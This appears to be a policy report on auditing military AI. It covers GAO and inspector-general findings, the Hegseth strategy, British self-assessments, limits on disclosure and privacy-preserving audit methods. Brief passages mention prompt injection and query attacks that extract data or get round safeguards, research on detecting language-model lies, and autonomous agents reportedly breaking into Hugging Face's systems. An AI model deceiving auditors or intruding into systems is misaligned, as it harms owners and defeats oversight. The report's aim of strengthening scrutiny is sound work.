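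The section on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity, and the department's acquisition chief had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.

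These demands concern a model's political slant and its supplier's terms, and they cover little of what an auditor would want to know about the vehicle detector. An objectivity benchmark might expose a chatbot that gives false answers about history, but it would probably not show whether the detector confuses tractors with tanks at dusk. Removing a supplier's limits on a model may make it more useful to a commander but does not make it more accurate.

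In the memorandum, Hegseth did not withdraw or mention the 2020 ethical principles, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new directives. An auditor can still use the older principles and tenets, but a programme manager might reasonably reply that they no longer describe the department's priorities.

The strategy also leaves less time for checks. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Testers would have at most those 30 days to examine a new version, train operators on its weaknesses and record the results. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons, but it can apparently waive the Responsible AI tenets, which come from a memo.

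### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth defends the strategy by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the objectives people intended. He made the same argument in a speech at SpaceX in January, calling it unacceptable that the department's committees work in cycles of months and years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers the urgency appropriate but expects alignment to become more important as the armed forces use more AI.

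Some of GAO's evidence supports Hegseth. The department took four years to finish 35 of 64 tasks, so it will struggle to write rules for models that change every few months. Most of GAO's own survey answers were more than a year old when it published them.

But GAO found little sign that Responsible AI checks held projects back. The council could hardly have delayed projects during the months when it didn't meet, and the seven unfilled posts would have created little paperwork. The Air Force's difficulty in learning from other components suggests that weak coordination may waste time. If so, a working council and a few more experts could speed up adoption, as the 2022 plan predicted.

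This evidence is also limited because GAO's published figures do not compare how long projects took with and without these checks. Hegseth also complains about contracting, hiring, data sharing and permission to connect software to military networks, any of which could cause more delay than Responsible AI does. Removing those obstacles might help a great deal without weakening any test of whether a system works.

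A bigger problem is that weighing the two risks requires some estimate of each. Suppose an army has a new counter-drone gun that would save two soldiers a week, and a proper test would take six weeks. Waiting would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose also that the software might have a fault that would make it shoot down an airliner carrying 150 people, and that the test would reveal the fault. If the chance of this is 5%, fielding the gun untested would cause 7.5 deaths on average, and Hegseth is right. If the chance is 10%, it would cause 15, and the army should wait. The decision changes at 8%, and a team that has never looked for the fault cannot know whether the chance is above or below that.

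GAO's survey suggests that the department may often lack this estimate. Four of the ten officials had identified no operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs. Fielding quickly and fixing faults later is reasonable for many kinds of software, but only if someone is watching for them. The strategy calls for field experiments with feedback "within days not years", so its supporters have good reason to want monitoring from the first day.

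Hegseth also applies the same judgement to very different systems. The strategy's first seven projects include chatbots for three million staff and AI agents that could help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Delay probably is the greater risk with chatbots, because a clerk can correct a bad draft the same afternoon. But a wrong strike can't be undone, and a fault in targeting software could repeat it many times before anyone notices.

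### The inspector general's work

In an evaluation published in November 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general found slow policymaking, two years before GAO did. The evaluation was meant to cover both how the CDAO made AI policy and how it bought and developed AI products. The inspectors found so much unfinished policy that they dropped the second part and said they would consider returning to it later. The evaluation therefore contains no findings about AI purchases, although its title still refers to the acquisition process.

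The central problem was that the CDAO itself had no charter. The department created the office by merging four others and set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining its powers. Two years later, the directive was still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to the four old offices, and the drafts would have replaced or cancelled only six of them. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for some of it.

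Such confusion can affect the people using a system. If a detector fails because of a fault in the cloud service it runs on, two offices might each expect the other to repair it. The inspectors did not report an actual case of this kind. Their main concern was lost benefits rather than harm, and they concluded only that the department "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI". They based this conclusion on documents and interviews with four central offices.

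The CDAO's office disputed part of the criticism, saying it already had guidance for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy. It asked the inspectors to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The inspectors refused because they had no evidence for that explanation. They closed their first recommendation after receiving the finished guidance, but kept open the second, which covered the directive and a more detailed instruction. The directive was in force by the time of GAO's 2026 report. In June 2026, the inspectors began checking the status of open recommendations from five earlier evaluations, including this one, according to DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

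The follow-up also covers an evaluation of Maven, which comes closer to a system in military use. The department's inspectors carried it out with those of the NGA, which took over Maven's imagery analysis in December 2022. The full report, from February 2026, is classified, and DoD OIG (2026) offers no redacted version. The official web record of Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows one open recommendation, with "Report is Classified" in place of its text.

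The NGA's inspectors nevertheless published a summary, and what appears to be the same recommendation, in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They found that the agency had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its own work and supplying it to other parts of the department, in line with policy, but that it had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. They recommended a documented process with milestones, a plan for maintaining the software and a way to handle requests from the units that use it.

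One command might want Maven to recognise a new kind of missile launcher, while another wants it to stop missing tanks in snow. Without an agreed process for choosing between these requests, the more senior or persistent command may get its way, even if the other problem is more dangerous. The summary gives no error rates, so the public cannot learn from it whether Maven still has trouble with snow. The inspectors set out to assess how well the agency had adopted and supplied Maven, which an agency can do well even if the software makes many mistakes.

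The follow-up covers five evaluations, two on quantum technologies and three on AI. Two of the AI evaluations are classified: the one on Maven and one from 2023 on how defence intelligence agencies use software to process human language. The only public AI evaluation is about policies and responsibilities. So the lack of public findings about systems doesn't show that inspectors never examine them. They may publish findings about a missing charter more readily because such findings reveal nothing useful to an enemy.

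### Britain's senior officers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises statements from its Responsible AI Senior Officers, who cover 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. Each officer reports on their own organisation, so the document is a self-assessment, not an audit.

The ministry said its work on Responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built the requirements of JSP 936 into their existing checks. A minority said they were not yet using AI. The ministry also reported that it had not finished putting its general policy into practice for particular uses, including complex and risky ones.

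The officers' biggest shared problem was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some organisations lacked the knowledge to be what the ministry calls "intelligent customers", so they could struggle to tell a good AI product from a bad one. Officers also wanted more consistent contract terms. The Pentagon is short of staff too, but partly for a different reason. It had authorised ten posts and did not expect to fill the empty ones during a reorganisation. Its leaders could change this. Britain's problem may take longer to solve, because the ministry has to recruit experts, train specialists and improve its other staff's understanding of AI.

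The ministry's more positive conclusions are difficult to check. It concluded that governance in its organisations matches their level of AI activity, and that they manage ethical risks appropriately. But it gave no total for AI projects, no breakdown by risk rating and no count of projects that officers had stopped or sent to ministers. The report also includes none of the auditable evidence that JSP 936 requires. The shortage of experts gives some further reason to doubt these conclusions, since an organisation without enough qualified people may not notice that its checks are inadequate.

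The ministry says little about individual systems, partly because it makes the officers responsible for processes, not for assuring individual systems. They do not develop, test or certify AI, so an officer could do the job well without knowing how often a particular target-recognition model is wrong. Project teams and technical experts should have that information, but the report does not include their results.

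The ministry ends by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text doesn't list them, which leaves Parliament with little to follow up a year later. GAO's unflattering figures make progress easier to check, because in October 2027 anyone can ask whether the CDAO's office has filled more than three posts and finished more than 35 tasks.

### From organisations to systems

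Comparable public audits of military AI are scarce outside the United States, even in countries with well-established national audit offices, such as the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and France. This makes it hard to say whether the American problems are unusual. The Pentagon's record may look worse than others partly because GAO and the inspectors publish so much about it.

Findings about organisations are still useful, if indirect, evidence about their systems. A shortage of experts makes it more likely that a faulty detector will pass its tests, and a lack of monitoring makes it more likely that the fault will last. But a commander can't use these findings to determine whether a particular detector is faulty, because an understaffed team may have built an excellent one and a well-run office with a full set of policies may have bought a bad one.

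GAO could narrow this gap by returning to the same ten cases and asking for each system's requirements, latest test results, monitoring records and a list of changes since approval. It could then count how many systems met their requirements and how many had got worse since deployment. Ten cases would still be too few to represent the department, but the findings would be based on records of how the systems performed rather than on what officials expected or remembered.

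## What can be disclosed without helping an adversary?

After auditors measure how well a military system performs, someone has to decide who may see the results. DCAF advises disclosing unclassified information about data sources, algorithms and decision-making, but officials must still decide what is classified. In the United States, they often get it wrong. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that slow innovation and trap useful data, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). An Air Force notice in August had described high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of CNAS told DefenseScoop that in many cases most of the information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to be a serious worry.

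A "secret" stamp is therefore weak evidence that releasing a document would do harm. A more useful test is what an overseer could check with each piece of information and what an enemy could do with it.

### Data sources

If the army with the vehicle detector discloses where its training images came from, overseers can check whether they match the places where the detector flies and whether anyone collected them unlawfully. Military datasets can include civilians' biometric records and communications, and armies can rarely ask these people for consent, according to Biometric Update's *Transparent warfare*, a summary of Afina and Grand-Clément's paper on military data. If an army says it uses phone records to score people, lawyers can question whether that is legal without seeing the records.

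An enemy would look for gaps in the training data. If the army publishes that only 2% of its images show snow, the enemy has a reason to move its tanks in snow. If the datasheet names a public website as a source, the enemy can upload altered pictures there before the next retraining. Publishing the images themselves would reveal even more, including how sharp the cameras are and where the drones have flown, and could expose the civilians in them.

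A general description is much safer to disclose. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine's battlefield data includes images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Russia learns little from this list because it already knows what it sends to the front. Ukraine's defence ministry has also said that systems trained on the data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. That figure also reveals little, but it is not much use to an overseer because it leaves out how often the systems are wrong.

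Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination, as Wallin warned. Suppose the army publishes a contract for pictures of vehicles in snow, a job advertisement for people who can recognise one neighbouring country's equipment, and a datasheet that lists a new long-range camera. Someone who reads all three might guess where the army is preparing to operate. Each document may come from a different office, where nobody has seen the other two.

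### Algorithms

People who ask an army to disclose its "algorithm" could mean the type of model, its code, its weights or the confidence score at which it raises an alert. An overseer can use the type and version to look up known weaknesses and check that the test results belong to the model in service. The weights are one of the most dangerous things to release. They would help an enemy as much as an auditor, because the enemy could test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer without risking a vehicle.

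Keeping the weights secret does not stop every attack. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used ordinary query access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or get round its safeguards. A language model's standing instructions are also sensitive, because an enemy who knows them can write a better prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to make the model ignore those instructions.

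Even the name of a model can help an enemy. If the army built a detector from a model that anyone can download, the enemy can practise fooling the original and hope the same tricks work on the army's version. The name of a model that the army developed itself and never released would be much less useful.

Deciding which test results to publish is harder. Commanders and auditors need the detector's separate scores for desert (98%) and forest (68%), but an enemy who saw them would have another reason to stay in the forest. The overall score of 95% would not reveal this weakness, but it would mislead the public. The army could instead publish how many of the required conditions the detector passed, such as seven out of eight, and tell only cleared readers which one it failed.

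### Decision processes

A description of the decision process shows who approves a strike, what evidence they must see besides the software's recommendation, and who can stop the strike. A legislator could learn from it, for example, that nobody has to check how old a database entry is before an attack.

An enemy gains more from learning numbers than rules. If it knows that a unit can check 200 alerts an hour, it can put out enough decoys to overwhelm the analysts. If it knows that alerts with a confidence score below 0.9 never reach an analyst, it knows how far its camouflage has to lower the score. But it gains very little from learning that a named commander must approve each strike. Some details fall in between, such as a minimum review time of two minutes. Publishing it might help a missile crew decide how quickly to move, but only if the crew also knew when the army had spotted it.

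Armies could therefore publish most of their rules with little risk. In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for CIGI, Marijan (2025) urges states that use AI decision-support systems to share more about time pressure, operators' training and safeguards. Sharing this information would also help an army that follows good procedures, because critics could compare it with anonymous accounts.

### What each audience needs

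In an earlier paper, *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, for an army's own personnel, from external transparency, for everyone else. Governments find internal transparency much easier to promise. By January 2025, 54 states had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI, under which methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent to "their relevant defense personnel". An army could meet that standard without disclosing anything to its parliament.

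People inside the army also need different kinds of information. An operator needs to know what the system is doing now, while an investigator has to work out later why it acted as it did. An Israeli colonel quoted by Marijan was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning he wanted to follow the critical steps but did not need to understand every part of the model. That may be enough for an operator, but an investigator trying to establish whether the software or a person caused a wrongful death may need more.

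| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Whether to trust this alert | Conditions in which the system is weak, confidence, age of the data |
| Internal auditors | Whether the system works as claimed | Everything, including raw test results and logs |
| Legislators | Whether to fund, restrict or investigate it | Uses, error rates by condition, incidents, changes since approval |
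| Allies | Whether to act on its output | Version, test conditions, known limits, a way to report faults |
| Other states | Whether a deployment or accident is a threat | Doctrine, limits on autonomy, quick notice of accidents |
| The public | Whether to accept these uses, and whom to hold responsible | Uses, kinds of data, human checks, civilian harm |

Legislators need error rates only if they will use them, and many will need technical staff to explain the figures. The law may require an army to give them the rates either way. The public needs more than the lists of use cases that some governments publish, because an entry such as "target recognition" does not show whether a person checks the targets.

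### Exchange between states

Rival states will not show each other their error rates, but they may still want to avoid a war started by a software fault. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolò Miotto of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) proposes building on an existing agreement among OSCE states, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Under the Vienna Document, states exchange information about their forces, budgets and military plans so that they are less likely to misread each other's intentions. The document does not cover military AI.

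Miotto proposes voluntary versions of several of its measures:

- In their exchanges on defence planning, states would include AI budgets, research, new equipment that uses AI, and doctrine. Senior officers and diplomats could then discuss these at the OSCE's existing seminars on military doctrine.
- After a dangerous incident involving AI, the state responsible would explain it through a designated contact. States would also share a record of the place, the equipment and the type of failure.
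- When a state fields a major new weapon that uses AI, it would demonstrate it to the others. It could show an armoured vehicle steering itself round obstacles without sharing the software or the training data.

The proposal for incidents is probably the most valuable. Miotto's example is a drone whose navigation fails and takes it into a rival's airspace. The rival could mistake this for an attack, and a quick call might keep it from responding with force. But a state could send a drone across the border on purpose and blame the software. The rival would be more likely to believe the explanation if the drone turned back or the state afterwards offered its flight data.

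Demonstrations would be much less informative about safety. The host would choose the route and the weather, so a vehicle that drives perfectly in front of foreign officers might still fail in fog. Miotto accepts that demonstrations would be limited in scope. Their purpose is to show what a state intends to do with AI, and a neighbour may care more about why a drone is at its border than how well it recognises tanks.

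Miotto doubts that states will publish system cards for rivals to read, because admitting a system's limits would expose military weaknesses. There is also no agreed way to verify the cards' contents. But states have managed less intrusive exchanges. Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges on doctrine and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Miotto thinks an update of the OSCE's Vienna Document is unlikely soon because of Russia's war against Ukraine, so like-minded states may have to start on their own.

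Marijan suggests a wider system of annual reports, possibly under the United Nations, covering doctrine, types of AI systems, safety measures and incidents, including near misses. A neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross could hold and assess the data. Because reporting would be voluntary, the least careful states could stay out. Marijan hopes that wider participation would put pressure on them. That pressure seems more likely to work on states that want their allies' trust.

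### Means of partial disclosure

Standard summaries, such as system cards and datasheets, let readers compare systems and notice missing information. An army could fill in the same template for each system and produce a full version for cleared readers and a shorter one for the public. If it marks the lines it removes, public readers will know what kind of information was withheld.

Aggregate results hide individual cases only if the army keeps track of what it has already released. Suppose it reports that an AI detector found 950 of 1,000 vehicles in tests. A later report leaves out one test site and gives 930 of 975. Anyone can subtract the figures and learn that the detector found 20 of 25 vehicles, or 80%, at the missing site. If the site is a known winter training ground, an enemy has learned something about how the detector performs in snow, although neither report mentions snow.

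Delayed release works well for facts that lose their value, such as where drones flew last year. It works less well for weaknesses in a system, because a new version may still have them. Before publishing an old detector's failures, the army should run the same tests on the current one.

Redaction lets the owner of the information decide what readers cannot see. In one case from the AI industry, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. In a military inquiry, a cleared reviewer from outside the chain of command could read the full and redacted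 versions and state publicly whether the cuts change the conclusions.

Cleared reviewers can see much more than the public, but they usually cannot publish their evidence, so the public has to trust their judgement. The government also decides who gets a clearance. Reviewers also need enough time, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading commercial models still get days rather than weeks for their work.

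### Testing a model without taking it away

An army could also let outsiders test a model through a controlled interface like the one Casper and colleagues propose. The owner can set rules for use and withdraw access later, as *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the non-profit OpenMined lets researchers query data without seeing it. A researcher writes a question as code, the data's owner approves it, and the code runs on the owner's data. The researcher receives only the answer. In one project, researchers tested whether the video platform Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos more than other videos. They wrote their code using mock data, never saw the real records, and found no disproportionate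 promotion of highly suggestive videos.

A more ambitious trial involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, each of which wanted to keep information from the other. OpenMined put the model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours after setup. But it was a rehearsal that used no secret material, since the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset. Beers and Toner expect that using this method on the largest models will take significant further engineering.

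An army could use the same method with a humanitarian organisation that has 400 photographs of ambulances and does not want to reveal where it took them. The two sides would load the army's detector and the photographs into an enclave and receive only the number of ambulances that the detector flagged as military vehicles, for example 12 (3%). Neither side would have to show the other what it had loaded.

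This leaves two problems. In OpenMined's projects so far, the owner could refuse any question, so an army could reject the ambulance test. It could also load a better model for the test than the one on its drones. To rule that out, a cleared inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested files with one taken from a drone in service.

How much access outsiders need depends on what they want to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the networks' access to the audited model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. More queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to a different question as the real one. Access to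 one internal layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models.

None of these models was military, and the first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves. If the results also hold for military models, an army could let reviewers measure error rates using many test images, without giving them access to the weights. Reviewers who suspected the army of falsifying the answers would need to examine more than the model's outputs.

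Armed forces already give outsiders controlled access to secret data when they want something in return. Ukraine will let up to 12 British companies train AI on its battlefield images without the data leaving a protected platform called Avengers Labs, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that in January Ukraine announced another secure environment, Dataroom, where its own defence companies can train and validate algorithms. These companies build weapons rather than audit them, but if a country at war can give foreign companies such access, it is hard to argue that a cleared auditor could never have it.

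### A sample disclosure sheet

The sheet below is for the hypothetical vehicle detector. Lines marked "Cleared" are for outside overseers with security clearance, such as a parliamentary committee's staff. Lines marked "Withheld" stay with the programme and the army's own auditors.

| Line | Entry | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alerts analysts to military vehicles in drone video; staff may not use it to compile strike lists | Public | The enemy already expects armies to search drone video |
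| Human checks | An analyst checks every alert, and a commander approves any strike | Public | Lets the public compare the rule with later events |
| Kinds of data | The army's own video, bought images and synthetic images | Public | Too general to reveal gaps |
| Data by terrain | 90% desert, 10% forest | Cleared | Shows where the detector is probably weak |
| Flight locations | Coordinates and dates of the video | Withheld | Reveals past missions; overseers can use the terrain figures |
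| Model version | Detector 4.2, with the name of the model it came from | Cleared | An enemy could practise on the original |
| Weights | The model files | Withheld | Overseers can run tests on the army's computers instead |
| Test summary | Met every requirement for its approved use | Public | Commits the army to a claim that overseers can check |
| Detailed results | Finds 98% of vehicles in desert and 68% in forest | Cleared | Tells an enemy where to hide |
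| Alert threshold | Confidence of 0.90 | Cleared | Helps an enemy design camouflage |
| Analysts' errors | Accepted 40 of 50 wrong recommendations last month | Cleared, public after a year | Suggests that decoys would work |
| Civilian harm | Number of confirmed cases involving the detector | Public | The dead and their families have a strong claim to an answer, and the total reveals little |

The hardest decision is whether to disclose analysts' errors. Publishing an 80% acceptance rate for wrong recommendations would encourage an enemy to build decoys, which is a better reason for secrecy than the embarrassment it would cause the army. Delaying publication by a year gives the army time to improve its checks, and a fixed date makes it harder to postpone publication indefinitely.

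The army should first give all the lines it plans to publish to a few analysts who have not worked on the detector. With a day and an internet connection, they could try to work out what the army left out. If they guess that the detector is weak in forest, the army can change the wording before an enemy makes the same guess.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason to keep a software flaw secret is that every copy has it. If a camouflage net defeats one detector, it defeats the same detector in every brigade at once. The army cannot take the information back, and the official who releases it does not know what the enemy already knows. Disclosure may also be one-sided, since democracies tend to disclose more than authoritarian states, as Marijan notes.

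The argument that disclosure helps an adversary is convincing for a model's weights and the details of its weaknesses. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. An image detector has no equivalent of a key, so anyone with the weights can look for ways to fool it.

One argument for disclosure is that secrecy often hides a fault from the army more than from the enemy. Suppose an enemy sends out 40 lorries, 20 of them under a new kind of net. The army destroys 12 of the uncovered lorries and only 2 of the covered ones, which gives the enemy good evidence that the net works. The army's log contains 14 successful detections and no record of the lorries the detector missed. If one unit discovers the problem but marks its report secret, other units may go on trusting the detector while the enemy orders more nets.

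This reply works best in a long war, when the enemy can experiment. Before the first battle, the enemy may know nothing about the detector, so secrecy protects much more. The argument also mainly supports telling users, auditors and allies about faults, and does not show that the army should publish the forest results.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the public lines on the sheet. Knowing the rule that a commander approves each strike doesn't help an enemy hide a tank. Keeping such rules secret mostly protects the army from questions about whether it followed them.

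### Trade secrets

Suppliers also keep secrets, sometimes from the army that uses their product. They usually worry about competitors, so they object more to publication than to a confidential inspection. An army can therefore offer to examine training data in a locked room and promise not to publish it. This addresses the supplier's commercial objection, but it does not help if the supplier refuses to let anyone find the product's faults.

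Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that an army relying on a supplier's documents may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused a request or changed an answer. They propose that the state own the software around the model, including the logs and the controls that set which version runs. The supplier could then keep its methods secret while the army recorded every input, output and human decision. These records would help an army investigate an incident but would not reveal bad labels in the supplier's training data. The proposal is untested, and Wei and Shu withhold their own algorithms as trade secrets.

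The evidence on what suppliers disclose voluntarily is better, although it comes from American local government. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, uses to ask vendors about their products. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements.

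Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", which could describe almost any vision system. On performance, 21 forms contained no results, though 18 of those included the name of a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products.

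The interviews help explain why. Some vendors treated the form as advertising because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. Others feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain their answers, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. Agencies wanted evidence of quality, but some also used the forms to start longer conversations with vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend this use, along with independent audits, trials or tests before an agency relies on a product. They advise the coalition not to certify quality from the forms alone.

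Military suppliers might disclose more, because an army can keep their answers confidential and often has more money to spend than a city. The study did not test this. But a supplier that does not know what went into the model it bought could not disclose it even in confidence, so the army would have to ask the original developer or rely on its own tests. Marijan warns that developers can manipulate the certificates they write for themselves.

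The wording of the questions may matter too, because a vendor can answer "How do you measure performance?" with just "accuracy". An army could instead ask how many of 500 vehicles in forest the detector found, who chose the images and which version was tested, and treat any unanswered question as a failed requirement.

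## What do armed forces disclose now?

Each year the US government publishes a list of the ways it uses AI, but leaves out those of the armed forces. The 2025 list has about 3,600 entries, nearly 70% more than the year before, and omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, FedScoop reported. Outsiders have to piece together information about American military AI from audits, contracts, speeches and leaks.

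### The federal inventory

US civilian agencies publish an inventory of their AI, with one entry for each use case, and update it every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), required them to publish their entries by late January 2026. Agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic research. They can also withhold entries on legal grounds, but not out of "a desire to conceal inefficiency, violations of law, or administrative error".

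The Advancing American AI Act exempted the Defense Department from its AI inventory requirement, according to CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). The department said it was building an internal inventory instead. The exemption also limits what auditors can compare. GAO left the department out of the part of its work that reviewed agencies' inventories for uses of generative AI.

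Secrecy makes a poor case for a blanket exemption, because the general rules already protect secret systems. Without the exemption, the department could still withhold its targeting software, but it would probably have to list office tools such as GAMECHANGER and the software that matches personnel to jobs. Job-matching software can treat people unfairly, and an enemy gains little from knowing that it exists.

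The exemption does not cover waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, such as testing before deployment, if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. OMB requires agencies, including the Defense Department, to publish a summary of each waiver. If an agency withholds the use case from the public, it must still publish how many safeguards it waived. In late 2024, the department said it had no waivers to report and was not planning any. That is only mildly reassuring, because a reader without the inventory cannot tell which systems the safeguards apply to.

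Joining the inventory would help outsiders less than they might expect. The table shows how the department could fill in the civilian form for the hypothetical vehicle detector if it were classed as "high-impact", the category with the most questions.

| Field on the form | Possible entry | What a reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and outputs | Alerts analysts to military vehicles in drone video | Whether anyone also uses it to compile strike lists |
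| Supplier | The company's name | What the contract lets the army inspect |
| Training and test data | "Drone video and synthetic images" | How many images show forest |
| Testing before deployment | Yes | The results |
| Independent review | Yes | Who carried it out and what they found |
| Continuous monitoring | Yes | Whether accuracy has fallen |
| Training for operators | Yes | How many wrong alerts they accept |

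The form has no field for an error rate, so a detector that finds 98% of vehicles could have the same entry as one that finds 68%. Officials answer most of the safety questions by choosing from a list, which makes the answers easy to count but hard to check.

Civilian agencies make mistakes in their AI inventories too. In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. Some had left out whether a system was in use or still in planning, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. Of about 1,200 entries, only about 200 described AI that agencies were already using. GAO told the 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but it still found gaps in the new version from the Department of Homeland Security. These mistakes are a reason to publish inventories, because more readers can then look for errors.

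### Counting the systems

The Defense Department has struggled to count its own AI projects. In March 2022, GAO found that the department's first inventory, from April 2021, left out classified activities. The inventory also left out projects funded from operations and maintenance accounts, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Those accounts pay for running costs, so the inventory could have missed a tool that a unit subscribed to. Officials expected to find more projects but could not estimate how many.

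The remaining list was partial, and most of the work on it was unfinished. The Air Force had 80 projects and the Marine Corps 33. The combatant commands and other defence organisations had about 125 between them, only eight of which were funded from the procurement budget. A reader could have learned from the list that the department was doing a lot of research, but not which systems units were using in operations.

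GAO recommended a high-level plan or roadmap for completing the inventory. It later closed the recommendation because the department had sent OMB a roadmap with milestones and expected completion dates, but it did not say that the inventory was finished. The inventory was meant for Congress and the department's own leaders, so even a complete one might never have reached the public.

The public totals don't show whether military AI is growing or shrinking. The department reportedly had more than 800 unclassified AI projects by 2023, and officials counted 378 use cases in February 2026. But projects and use cases are different units, and officials thought the 2026 count was too low. Also, if an army replaces 50 chatbots with one, its count falls by 49 even if twice as many people use the new one.

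A count of use cases also gives equal weight to very different systems. A prototype with six testers could be one use case, and so could GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, which had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### The Pentagon's public AI site

The department has run a public website about its AI for years. In spring 2026, CDAO used it to present its mission of accelerating adoption "from the boardroom to the battlefield" and its "Pace-Setting Projects", the first of which concerns drone swarms. CDAO listed among the year's milestones a million users of GenAI.mil and new drone capabilities that went from development to trained operators in 90 days. The site moved to si.mil when the office took its new name in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence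 Office* (2026).

These milestones measure activity. Ninety days is fast, but the figure doesn't show how often the drones chose the wrong object or lost contact with their operators. The user counts are also hard to reconcile. The site reported nearly 40 million prompts from a million people, or about 40 each. In June, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". At one prompt each per day, they would have entered 40 million in under four weeks. Either use had grown very quickly or many of those people were not daily users.

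The department has been more open about its methods. It has published its ethical principles, a Responsible AI toolkit and open-source software for testing models. An outside engineer can download the software and see how the department might test a detector. But in 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, took its Responsible AI guidelines off its website, and it is unclear whether the unit still follows them.

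The guidelines had asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they measured performance. In 2022, the unit reviewed the results and found that suppliers often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. Publishing the worksheets would therefore have revealed many gaps. The unit also found that the department did not have the right staff or tools to check compliance.

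### Following the money

Contracts and budgets are among the best public evidence of what the Pentagon is buying. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) used public records and expert interviews to trace military spending on AI. They concluded from spending forecasts that the cost of AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could surpass $75 billion. Five of their examples, including one for computing infrastructure, happen to add up to that amount.

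| Programme | Amount | Why AI may cost much less |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile shield | $25 billion from Congress | It also needs interceptors and sensors |
| Augmented-reality headsets for soldiers | Up to $22 billion | The programme had cost only about $1.5 billion by 2023 |
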